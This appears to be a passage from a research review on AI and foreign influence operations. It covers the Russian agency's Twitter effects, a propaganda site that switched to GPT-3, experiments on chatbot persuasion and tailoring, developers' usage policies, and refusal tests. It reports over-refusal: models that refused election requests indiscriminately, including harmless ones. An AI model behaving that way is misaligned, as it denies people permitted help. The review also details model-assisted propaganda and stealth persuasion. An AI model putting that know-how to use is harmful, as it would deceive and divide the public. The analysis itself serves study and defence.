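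Eady and colleagues then looked at whether people with more exposure had changed more between the two surveys. They asked people for their views on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, and where they thought the two candidates stood on them. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's opinions, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or how they voted. Their best estimate was that exposure had lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a plausible range from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

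Even the top of that range would be a small effect. About 21% of American adults used Twitter, so a gain of 0.78 points among them would be about 0.16 points across the electorate, assuming they voted at the same rate as everyone else. Trump's narrowest wins were in Michigan (about 0.23 points), Pennsylvania (0.72) and Wisconsin (0.77), and he would still have become president if he had lost any one of them.

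### People who interacted with the agency's accounts

Eady and colleagues measured polarization as the distance a person sees between two candidates' policies. They didn't measure whether Americans came to dislike each other more, which was at least part of the agency's aim.

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) measured affective polarization in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*. They surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, in October and again in November 2017. Respondents rated the other party from 0 to 100 and said whether they would be unhappy to work closely with its supporters or have one marry into the family. The researchers used a list of the agency's accounts, supplied by Twitter, to see who had liked, retweeted or followed them, or had a friend who mentioned them.

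Interacting with the accounts had no significant effect on either measure of dislike, two measures of political opinion, or two measures of which political accounts people followed. About 19% of participants had interacted with the agency, but on average these interactions made up only 0.1% of their Twitter activity. Interactions were most common among people who already followed mainly their own side. Bail and colleagues suggest that the agency may have failed to polarize people because it mostly reached those who were already polarized.

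### What the null results rule out

The test of affective polarization was small. Bail and colleagues left out everyone who had interacted with the agency before the first survey, so their main comparison was between 44 people who first did so during that month and 1,106 others. A simple comparison of groups this size would usually miss an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If it is 20 points for ratings of the other party, the agency could have lowered those ratings by five points and the study would probably have missed it. The researchers' statistical model may have been somewhat more sensitive, but even a drop of three or four points in a month would be a success for a propagandist.

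A longer test, from February 2016 to April 2018, included 213 people who had interacted with the agency. It found no effect either, but it measured only where people placed themselves between liberal and conservative. Twitter had also suspended many of the agency's accounts by late 2017, and the number active each day had fallen from about 300 to 100.

Eady and colleagues had a larger sample, and their tests ruled out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations for all but one of 18 outcomes. But ordinary political advertising has much smaller effects. In a large field experiment they cite, targeted advertisements shifted opinions by about 0.01 standard deviations. Their study therefore excludes a dramatic effect, but it could have missed one several times as large as that of a professional campaign. The evidence about very heavy exposure comes from only about 15 people, 1% of the 1,496 in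 the sample.

Neither study assigned exposure at random, so people who saw the agency's posts may have differed from the rest in ways that hid an effect or made one appear where there was none. Comparing each person's two surveys removes differences that stay constant, such as age or upbringing, but not those that change, such as a growing interest in politics during the campaign.

A more serious gap is that both studies covered only Twitter, while the agency did most of its careful sorting of people on Facebook and Instagram. DiResta and colleagues describe Twitter as a place for opportunistic chatter. The studies therefore provide little evidence on whether dividing people by race or religion made the messages work better. They are also not a good test of the effort to keep Black voters at home. Eady and colleagues' sample was roughly representative of American adults, so it probably included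 fewer than 200 Black people.

Other objections are harder to test. In a doctoral dissertation, Cantrell argues that studies of exposure may underestimate the harm because people partly choose what they see, because many participants had seen similar material before the research began, and because the studies focus on beliefs. On this view, a false story can increase dislike of the other party even among readers who don't believe it.

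The studies also leave out Russia's theft and release of Democratic Party emails, which reached voters mainly through the press. Defense One (2023) reports that two scholars disagree on whether the whole Russian effort, including the emails, helped Trump win. Kathleen Hall Jamieson thinks there is a visible link, while Alan Abramowitz found no evidence of one in the key states.

### A propaganda site before and after it adopted AI

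The agency's campaign can't show what generative AI changes, but Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a site that allows a direct comparison. DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian operation that spread invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One false story, that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, reached members of the US Congress. Apart from the invented stories, the site's articles mainly served to make it look real.

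Until around 20 September 2023, the operators copied these articles from other outlets almost word for word. They then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite them, and the published text sometimes contained traces of the operators' instructions to the model. These show that the operators wanted articles that favoured Republicans and were cynical about American support for Ukraine. Wack and colleagues compared the site's output before and after the change, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

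| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main sources | The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and Russia's RT | Fox News and Russian state media |
| Articles per day | 1 (baseline) | 2.4 times as many |
| Average mix of topics in an article (entropy) | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Score for mentioning guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Score for mentioning crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Score for American domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

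The rise in output is the clearest result. It probably isn't just a recovery from a quiet spell, because the researchers used the site's busier months as the baseline and left out a slump just before the change. They couldn't rule out that the operators made another change at the same time, such as hiring more staff.

The evidence for a wider range of topics is weaker than the figures suggest. Entropy is 0 for an article on a single topic and rises as the article mixes several. The researchers averaged the entropy of individual articles, so a site with ten articles on ten different topics would score 0 if each article covered only one. The increase therefore shows that articles mixed more topics on average. Better evidence of a wider range is that the operators could now use mainstream and Russian-language sources, since the software could translate them and add the desired slant.

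Guns and crime are divisive subjects in the United States, and their scores rose even after the researchers accounted for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. This could mean that the operators used AI to pick subjects that would anger Americans. They had the software score possible articles, but in the leaked explanations it rated the articles' importance and never mentioned divisiveness. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that the change in subjects may have been accidental, and the move to Fox News could explain much of it.

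In a test of persuasion, 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and readers of both sets found the site equally credible.

The operators more than doubled their output of articles without a measurable loss of persuasiveness. But the older articles were mostly other people's journalism, so the experiment doesn't compare GPT-3 with propagandists writing their own material. The extra output also wouldn't double the site's influence unless more people read it. Wack and colleagues had no readership figures for the site, and many of the AI-written posts that OpenAI has traced had few views.

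The experiment also asked about Ukraine, and participants didn't say how they felt about Americans on the other side. None of these three studies measured polarization among people who had actually encountered an AI-assisted operation. Newer work may have done so, but the best evidence about real audiences still comes from 2016 and 2017. Repeating the two exposure studies would need a platform's help, since both depended on Twitter's lists of the agency's accounts.

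### Harm from believing that interference works

Eady and colleagues raise the possibility that, if the agency's posts changed few minds directly, their main effect may have come from the public reaction to them. Americans who believed that Russia had swung the election had a reason to doubt the result, and that doubt may have made later claims of voter fraud easier to accept.

Belief in foreign influence on the 2016 election became partisan. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *Americans Knew About Russia's Election Meddling* (2017), 73% of Clinton voters and 70% of Trump voters perceived some foreign influence before the election. Afterwards the figures were 80% and 51%, widening the gap from three points to 29. FPRI's *Perceptions of Russian Interference in U.S. Elections Matter* (2019) found a strong partisan divide among 993 online survey respondents over whether Russian propaganda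 had influenced the result. This divide can't all be attributed to the agency, since Trump publicly questioned whether Russia had interfered, and his voters may have followed him.

Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (Tomz and Weeks, 2020) found that learning of even modest foreign meddling divided Americans by party. People were more likely to condemn the meddling and lose faith in democracy when the foreign country had helped the other side. *Russian meddling in U.S. elections* (Ross, Vaccari and Chadwick, 2022), an experiment with 916 social media users, concluded that news of disinformation's impact can affect trust in election results.

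Accusations of foreign influence can also hurt people with no ties to a foreign state. Chow and Levin argue in *Muddying the Waters* that public claims of foreign meddling damage protest movements. The Chinese campaign about data centres creates the same risk for Americans who complain about their electricity bills.

Disclosing an operation may still be better than keeping quiet about it. The Russian interference of 2016 was real, and Americans were right to believe it happened. If governments and companies had said nothing, the agency could have carried on undisturbed, and a later leak might have damaged trust more than prompt disclosure did. The experiments also measured people's immediate reactions to a piece of news, which may fade. Nobody has measured the direct and indirect effects of one operation on the same scale, so the claim that the indirect harm is larger is plausible but unproven.

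The reply doesn't excuse exaggeration, though. The best-known figure for the agency's reach on Facebook is 126 million people, but according to Eady and colleagues this was the number of users who could have seen its content over two years. An announcement that also included the agency's share of a typical user's feed would have warned the public just as well, and would have given people less reason to think that Russia had chosen their president.

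## Experiments on tailored political messages

The studies of Twitter users couldn't show whether sorting people by race or religion made the Internet Research Agency's messages work better. Experiments can test the effect of tailoring because researchers randomly assign people to get a tailored message or an ordinary one.

An operator who knows people's groups can choose whom to reach, for example by showing an article about a mosque only to people who live near it. The operator can also tailor the message, for example by giving Muslim and Christian neighbours different versions of the article. Most of the experiments test tailoring, so they do not measure how much an operator gains by choosing whom to reach.

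### A message written for one reader

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), an early test, found no benefit from tailoring. It recruited 8,587 Americans on an online survey platform and asked them for ten personal details, including age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote messages of about 200 words on sanctions against China, support for NATO, renewable energy or digital privacy. Some people got a message written without any information about them. Others got one tailored to between one and nine of their real traits, or to traits they didn't have. A control group read nothing. The table shows how much more readers supported the message's position, immediately after reading it, than the control group did.

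| Message | Gain in support, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Untailored | 6.20 |
| Tailored to the reader's real traits | 4.83 |
| Tailored to the wrong traits | 3.12 |

The tailored messages did slightly worse than the untailored ones, though the difference could be due to chance. Tailoring a message to nine traits worked no better than tailoring it to one. The untailored message was clearly more persuasive on China and NATO, and there was no reliable difference on the other two subjects.

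Operators usually have to guess who their readers are, so they may tailor messages to the wrong traits. If software mislabelled one reader in five, the tailored messages would gain about 4.5 points on average (0.8 × 4.83 + 0.2 × 3.12), compared with 6.2 for the message that required no guessing.

Hackenburg and Margetts offered three explanations. A good argument may work on most people, whatever their background. GPT-4 may misjudge what a group believes. Or it may know the group's most common view but write as if every member held it, which could put readers off. Studies that used language models to simulate survey respondents found that the models make both mistakes.

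The experiment tested one model from 2023, with one way of instructing it, on a sample that leaned Democratic. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with the two critics that the experiment doesn't prove tailoring can't work.

### Arguments with a chatbot

The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated subjects such as school uniforms online for about ten minutes, against either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the debates, the opponent knew the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

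GPT-4 with personal details about the people it debated had 81.2% higher odds of persuading them than a human opponent without those details, which means it was more persuasive 64% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. This comparison combines the effect of having the details with any difference between GPT-4 and human debaters. Isolating the effect of tailoring requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the details.

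Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this difference was statistically significant, but in September 2026 an *Author Correction* (2026) fixed a calculation error, and the difference was no longer significant. In the corrected estimate, tailoring raised the odds by 48.7%, with a plausible range from a fall of 2.9% to a rise of 127.6%. By the same conversion, tailored GPT-4 would beat untailored GPT-4 about 60% of the time, with a plausible range of 49% to 69%. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still cites the larger figure of 81.2% as the benefit of personalisation, without mentioning that the comparison was with human debaters.

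Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran much larger experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes. They tried three ways of using personal information: giving the model the person's opinion and the reasons for it, training models on conversations labelled with personal details, and using software to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, tailoring added 0.43 percentage points to the effect of a conversation (plausible range 0.22 to 0.64), and none of the methods added more than one point.

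Other changes helped much more:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Tailoring to the person | 0.4 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Using software to pick the most persuasive replies, with open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

Between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, which would matter less to a propagandist than to an honest campaign.

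Before three national elections, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots make the case for one candidate or the other to 2,306 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. On a scale from 0 (one candidate) to 100 (the other), people who had heard opposite arguments ended up 2.9 points further apart in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. Each chatbot was responsible for only part of the gap, about five points in Canada and Poland. Roughly a third of the American effect remained more than a month later.

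In Poland, Lin and colleagues also tested weaker versions of the chatbots. Withholding personal information from the chatbots reduced the gap by 1.6 points, which could be chance. Telling them not to use facts reduced it by 7.7 points. Tailoring did seem to matter for turnout among supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski, the liberal candidate, who said they were more likely to vote after talking to the tailored chatbot but not the untailored one. There was no such effect among supporters of his rival, Karol Nawrocki.

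In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), neither customised messages nor interactive ones were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The result for customised messages matches the other studies, but Hackenburg and colleagues found a large advantage for conversation.

### Why the results on tailoring differ

| Experiment | Personal information | Gain from tailoring | Could it be chance? |
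|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Up to nine demographic and political traits | −1.4 points | Yes |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six traits, mostly demographic | 48.7% higher odds | Yes |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions and reasons, sometimes with demographic traits | +0.4 points | No |
| Lin and colleagues, Poland | Stated political views | +1.6 points | Yes |

Some of the disagreement between the estimates may be due to chance, since the only one that clearly differs from zero is also the most precise. Salvi and colleagues held only 150 debates with tailored GPT-4, and the range around their estimate is wide enough to include a gain as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found.

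The format probably also affects how much tailoring helps. A chatbot can respond to what a person has just written, so even an "untailored" conversation adapts to its reader, and personal details supplied in advance may add little. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. This left it less room to adapt or to present many facts, so choosing the right argument at the start may have mattered more.

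The studies also used different personal data. Age and education are weak clues to what someone will find convincing, and personality may be a better one. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky found small but consistent gains from matching political advertisements to readers' personalities. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), Carrella, Simchon and colleagues found that the advantage persisted despite pop-up warnings in three further studies. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) also suggests that psychological traits work better than demographic ones, and that results depend on how researchers use the information.

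A third factor is the strength of the untailored message, because tailoring has more room to help when that message is weak. In Salvi and colleagues' study, untailored GPT-4 was not reliably better than a human debater. In the studies where tailoring added least, the untailored version already moved people by six to eight points. But tailoring doesn't always improve a weak message. In Hackenburg and Margetts' study, neither version of the message on renewable energy had a noticeable effect, probably because most participants already supported renewable energy.

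Hackenburg and Margetts cite a 2023 study by Ben Tappin and colleagues in which tailoring helped on some issues and not on others. According to a 2026 paper by Velez and colleagues, almost any message in that study moved opinion on a universal basic income, but opinion on an immigration policy shifted clearly only when the researchers matched the message to the reader. Foreign operators often use the subject of immigration, so this result is a reason not to dismiss tailoring altogether.

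### Tailoring compared with reach

An operator can also persuade more people by reaching more of them. Suppose a post reaches 250 people, which is typical of tweets by the Iranian network Storm-2035, and, very generously, that it shifts each viewer's opinion as much as nine minutes of talking to a chatbot did in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. That shift is 8.34 points when the chatbot has a basic instruction to persuade, and 8.77 points if tailoring adds the average gain of 0.43.

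| Version | People | Points per person | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untailored | 250 | 8.34 | 2,085 |
| Tailored | 250 | 8.77 | 2,193 |
| Untailored, with 13 more people | 263 | 8.34 | 2,193 |
| Untailored, with the audience of the most-viewed Rybar tweet | 150,000 | 8.34 | 1,251,000 |

Tailoring the message has the same effect as showing it to 13 more people. The totals are far too high, because a glance at a tweet is less persuasive than a conversation, but the comparison doesn't depend on them. If tailoring adds 0.43 to 8.34, it has the same effect as 5% more viewers, whatever the size of the audience. Even if tailoring made the message 50% more persuasive, that would equal only 125 more viewers, and the Rybar tweet had 600 times as many.

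Simchon and colleagues are more optimistic about tailoring. They extrapolate that it would persuade about 2,490 more people out of every 100,000 who see an advertisement. That adds up to many people for a large advertiser, but to about six in an audience of 250.

This comparison assumes that the operator can find more people. Sometimes the audience is fixed, as with the members of a parliament or a small exile community, and the operator can gain only by improving its messages. Language models have also made tailoring very cheap, so an operator may think a 5% improvement is worthwhile. The comparison also leaves out the benefit of choosing whom to reach. An operation that argues both sides of a dispute has to show each side the right posts, and it could do that without rewording them.

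### Persuading people and making them hostile

The experiments described so far mostly measured opinions or candidate preferences. Lin and colleagues also asked how warmly people felt towards each side, so their data show whether persuasion and hostility are correlated.

In the United States, the chatbots changed people's preferences between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump but had no measurable effect on feelings towards Democrats or Republicans. In Canada and Poland, they made people feel warmer towards the side their chatbot supported. People who talked to the chatbot supporting Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, ended up 3.9 points warmer towards Conservatives than people who talked to the one supporting his opponent. Polish participants ended up about five points warmer towards the voters of whichever candidate their chatbot supported. These chatbots had instructions to be positive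 and respectful, so the results don't show what an abusive one could do.

Most other experiments that measure hostility are designed to reduce it. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Americans talked to chatbots that presented themselves as belonging to one party. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed when the chatbot defied expectations, but for different reasons. People whose chatbot was from the other party but agreed with them felt warmer towards that party. Those whose chatbot was from their own party but disagreed with them felt cooler towards their own. Both changes count as less polarization, although only the first involves liking one's opponents more.

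*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) found at most a weak benefit from adding an AI partner to a task in which people wrote political arguments. When people argued for their own views, the task with AI reduced the gap in feelings slightly more than the task alone, though the difference could be due to chance. When they argued against their own views, adding the AI made no difference. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, based on a series of experiments, one of them longitudinal.

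Hostility can also change while opinions stay the same. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues gave one person in a divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed their policy positions. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that opinions can become more extreme while language becomes more civil. A developer that tested only whether its model could change people's policy views would therefore learn little about whether it could make groups hate each other.

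### Adding hostile posts to a feed

Researchers have good reasons not to run experiments that try to make people hate each other. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; later published in *Science*) came close to such an experiment by changing how often people saw hostile posts that were already circulating.

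During the 2024 American election campaign, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X installed a browser extension that could alter their feeds. A language model scored each political post for eight features, such as dislike of the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to compromise, and counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. After three days without changes, the extension altered some people's feeds for a week. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts further down the feed. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the reader's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group with unaltered feeds.

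| Change to the feed | People in the experiment | Change in warmth towards the other party (0 to 100) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 727 | +2.11 | +0.15 to +4.06 |
| More hostile posts | 529 | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. They measured the changes the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted. People who were shown more hostile posts also reported more anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards.

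This is the best evidence here that showing people more hostile material makes them dislike their opponents more. Bail and colleagues' study of the Internet Research Agency would also have missed effects this small.

A foreign operator, however, usually cannot control who sees its posts. Piccardi and colleagues added an average of 10.9 hostile posts a day to each person's feed, where people already saw about 158 posts a day. To give 100,000 people the same exposure for a week, an operator would need about 7.6 million views. At 250 views per post, that is more than 30,000 posts, which would have to keep reaching the same people. Eady and colleagues found only about four posts a day from the agency in the average feed. If the effect were proportional to the number of posts, one hostile post a day for a week would lower warmth by about 0.2 points.

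Hostile posts also don't seem to spread on their own. Political posts got more engagement than other posts in the study, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. The added posts had no significant effect on how often people visited X or liked and reposted posts there. To match the experiment, an operator would need the platform's ranking system, advertising or many ordinary users to spread its posts. A company that controls a feed could do it without writing any posts, and could also reduce hostility by moving hostile posts down.

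### What the experiments leave out

Researchers usually pay participants for their attention, tell them they are talking to an AI, and leave out the opposing voices and fake accounts they would meet online. These differences don't all bias the results in the same direction.

Payment probably matters most. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured the difference directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it as an ordinary assistant for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against some participants' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation during the final survey.

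The eight weeks of quiet persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the quiet persuasion moved 1% of people and the open conversation moved 21%. Although the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy, the chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations and never raised it with 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade. Those it did raise the subject with were not moved much either. People who seemed likely to give the chatbot more openings heard its arguments more than twice as often, but their opinions changed no more.

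The researchers could control everything this chatbot wrote, and they paid people to use it at least ten times a week. Foreign operators with a fake account on X have neither advantage, though they can bring up politics openly. Velez and colleagues' chatbot avoided doing so, but its users still rated it as more biased than the unmodified version and were less willing to keep using it.

Knowing that the source is an AI could help or hurt persuasion. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that an AI would try to persuade them. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, about three in four people who faced GPT-4 recognised it, and people who thought they were debating an AI moved closer to its view than people who thought they were debating a human. People may find it easier to concede to a machine, or they may have assumed that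 good arguments came from one. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. An operator who uses a false persona avoids that problem until somebody exposes the account.

The experiments also leave out opposing voices. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that in real politics many messages compete for attention and people can ignore any of them. Consistent with this, among the countries in Lin and colleagues' study, the chatbots had the least effect in the American presidential race, where voters had probably heard most of the arguments already.

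Changing someone's opinion also doesn't necessarily change what they do. In two experiments with 14,779 people, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that talking to an AI increased the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026). But the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that led to the most action. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the share of people who donated to charity was six percentage points higher with Claude Opus 4.6 than with a professional canvassing firm. Signing a petition and giving to charity are respectable and take a few minutes, so these results provide little evidence about whether a chatbot could get someone to join a riot.

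None of the experiments used a network of fake accounts. Such accounts could be more persuasive than a chatbot in a survey, since a persona can spend months befriending people and several personas can appear to agree with one another. They could also be less persuasive, because platforms remove them and people can scroll past their posts. The experiment with partisan chatbots shows that a speaker's apparent side affects how people feel about each party, which suggests that personas matter. But its participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot, unlike people who come across a fake account.

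## What AI models can refuse, and how well refusal works

The chatbots in the experiments on tailored messages followed the researchers' instructions, but developers can also train models to refuse requests. Unlike a takedown, a refusal comes before anything is posted. But a model usually has only the words of a request to judge by, and operators ask for many of the same things as honest people.

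Pollsters sort survey respondents into groups. Campaign staff want to know which arguments work on which voters. A mediator preparing talks between two hostile villages needs to know their grievances and which ones could start a fight, which is the same information someone would need to start one.

### What the developers' rules forbid

OpenAI has the strictest rules on political work. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and "demobilization", which usually means discouraging people from voting. The ban covers honest campaigns too. OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaign staff may use ChatGPT to summarise polls, analyse data and help draft a speech that a person will give.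 They may not use it to write different messages for different groups of voters, even if a person checks each message first, or to decide which voters get which message.

That definition leaves out much of what foreign operators do, since a comment about tariffs or immigration need not support or oppose any candidate, party or ballot measure. OpenAI has to rely on other bans, such as those on deceit, impersonation and manipulation, to act against a covert campaign like "Uncle Spam", which argued both sides of the tariff dispute.

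OpenAI also forbids users to classify individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, including by inferring sensitive attributes. Anyone who repeated Lee and colleagues' study today by having an OpenAI model guess which party Reddit users favoured would seem to break this rule. OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners.

Anthropic has loosened its limits on political use since 2024, when it barred Claude's users from promoting any candidate, party, issue or position. It narrowed the ban in September 2025 because users had said that it limited policy research, civic education and political writing (*Usage policy update*, 2025). The narrower rules still prohibited voter targeting. Anthropic announced another version in October 2026 (*2026 Usage Policy update*, 2026). That version took effect on 12 November without the blanket ban on personalised vote targeting, as Rijo (2026)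 reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now concentrates on deception, with a new section that bans fake personas, hidden sponsorship of messages meant to sway the public, and networks of outlets that pretend to be independent. It also bans building or selling tools for such campaigns, which would cover the Turkish company behind the Malaysian platform even if it had never run a campaign itself. Anthropic had prohibited all of this before, but the rules were scattered across several sections.

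The two companies therefore disagree about tailoring political messages to different groups of voters. An honest Malaysian party could apparently use Claude to write one message for rural Malay voters and another for urban Chinese voters, as long as it signed both, but it could not use ChatGPT to do this.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is shorter and older, and was last changed on 17 December 2024. It has no separate rule on influence operations or political targeting, but it bans impersonation, deceptive claims about democratic processes, hate speech, and tracking people without their consent. It allows exceptions for purposes such as education and science. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* described that update as a simplification that added no new policies.

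Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4, the open-weight models it released in April 2025, bans disinformation, fake online engagement and passing off the models' output as human work. Because the models are open-weight, Meta can do little to enforce these rules.

| Developer | Influence operations | Political targeting | Profiling | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans deceit, impersonation, election interference and fake grassroots activity | Bans segmented campaign messages and choosing who receives them | Bans classifying individuals by personal traits | 20 November 2026 |
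| Anthropic | Bans fake personas, hidden sponsors, networks of fake outlets and tools for running them | No general ban | Bans tracking people without consent and compiling files to harm them; allows aggregated analysis | 12 November 2026 |
| Google | No separate rule; bans impersonation and deceptive claims about democratic processes | No separate rule | Bans tracking people without consent | 17 December 2024 |
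| Meta (Llama 4) | Bans disinformation and fake engagement | No separate rule | Bans inferring sensitive details without a legal right to do so | April 2025 |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic bans all work for governments. OpenAI requires its approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses, and Anthropic can agree on different terms with government customers.

Usage policies set rules for users, but they may not show how the models will behave. For example, a user breaks OpenAI's rules by asking ChatGPT for three versions of a housing leaflet if the leaflet supports a party and the versions are for different groups of voters. ChatGPT can act on those details only if the user mentions them.

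### Four requests

The difficulty varies a lot between requests.

| Request | Honest people who might make it | What the rules allow | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort survey respondents into groups with similar opinions | Pollsters, parties, charities | Generally allowed; OpenAI bans using the groups to tailor campaign messages | Help |
| Summarise the main disputes in a country | Students, journalists, diplomats | Allowed | Help |
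| Rank grievances by how hostile they could make two groups | Mediators, scholars of conflict, police planning for unrest | No rule names it; bans on hatred or manipulation apply if the aim is hostile | Help in part, and refuse if the user wants the hostility |
| Write comments for both sides of a dispute under false local names | Novelists, teachers, researchers who build detection software | Banned if it would deceive readers | Refuse, unless the text is clearly fiction or labelled as an example |

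Sorting survey responses is usually harmless because the result describes groups. An anonymous survey of 2,000 people might show that older men in the countryside resent fuel taxes. But someone could use a list of 2,000 named people and their resentments to harass them. Anthropic's rules on surveillance reflect this by exempting aggregated or anonymised analysis. The exemption also helps some bad actors. Much of the analysis behind the Malaysian platform used census and electoral data for whole constituencies, so the project was clearly unacceptable because of its fake accounts.

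Refusing to summarise a country's disputes would achieve almost nothing. It would delay an operator who can read the local press by a few minutes, and it would make the model useless to a student writing an essay on the subject.

Requests to rank grievances are the hardest case, because a mediator trying to prevent violence needs to know which grievances are most dangerous. A model can describe the grievances, their history and what has calmed them before, but decline to suggest which wording would enrage people most. This partial answer helps a mediator more than an agitator, though both can use it. The refused part may also be less useful than it sounds, because a model's ranking of what enrages a group could rest on the same stereotypes as its simulated survey answers.

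Writing arguments for both sides of an issue is harmless in itself. A teacher preparing a debate might ask for ten arguments for tariffs and ten against, in the voice of ordinary people. The "Uncle Spam" operators, by contrast, published such comments under invented identities. A model can't detect this unless the user also asks it for the identities.

### Which signs should count

Deception is the most useful sign that a model should refuse a request. Few honest jobs require misleading readers about who is writing, so a model that refuses to invent a local resident for a real comment section turns away few people with a good reason. The exceptions are mostly easy to recognise. For example, a novelist may want comments written by an invented resident but doesn't need to post them from a real account.

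A stated hostile aim, such as making Sunnis hate Shia, should be enough reason for a model to refuse, even if every fact in its answer would be true. Operators admit their aims more often than one might expect. For example, the user who planned the campaign against Sanae Takaichi described it openly to ChatGPT, which refused to help.

A government client is weak evidence of misuse, since health ministries commission surveys and foreign ministries need briefings on other countries' quarrels. State involvement becomes important when the state wants to address another country's public while hiding its role. The model may also have no information about the client, since operators in China already hide their location to use ChatGPT.

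Targeting people by a protected trait, such as race or religion, is weak evidence of bad intent by itself. A vaccination campaign may need to address an ethnic minority in its own language, and a charity may want to raise turnout among Muslim voters. If models refused every request that mentioned ethnicity, they would often turn away minority organisations. The evidence is stronger if the user asks the model to infer the trait for named individuals, or if the message disparages the group.

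On this view, a model should refuse if the user asks for deception or openly wants hostility. If a request shows only the two weaker signs, the model could help with the general analysis but leave out anything about individuals. If it shows just one of them, the model should normally help in full.

A model that gives partial help has to predict which part of the request matters. In the tariff case, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT partly answered a request about a system to monitor "key persons". That partial answer may have withheld little of use, because many Chinese vendors already sell software that collects posts.

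### Tests of refusal

In 2024 Williams and colleagues tested 13 language models with DisElect, their set of 2,200 malicious requests for help with disinformation in British elections and 50 harmless requests. Most of the models broadly complied with the malicious requests. The few that refused them also refused harmless requests about elections, and were more likely to refuse to write from a right-wing perspective.

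*An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, April 2026) reports far better scores. Anthropic wrote 300 harmful requests, such as ones for election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as ones for campaign material. It counted an answer as appropriate if the model declined a harmful request or helped with a legitimate one. It also ran longer simulated conversations in which the other party worked step by step towards an influence operation.

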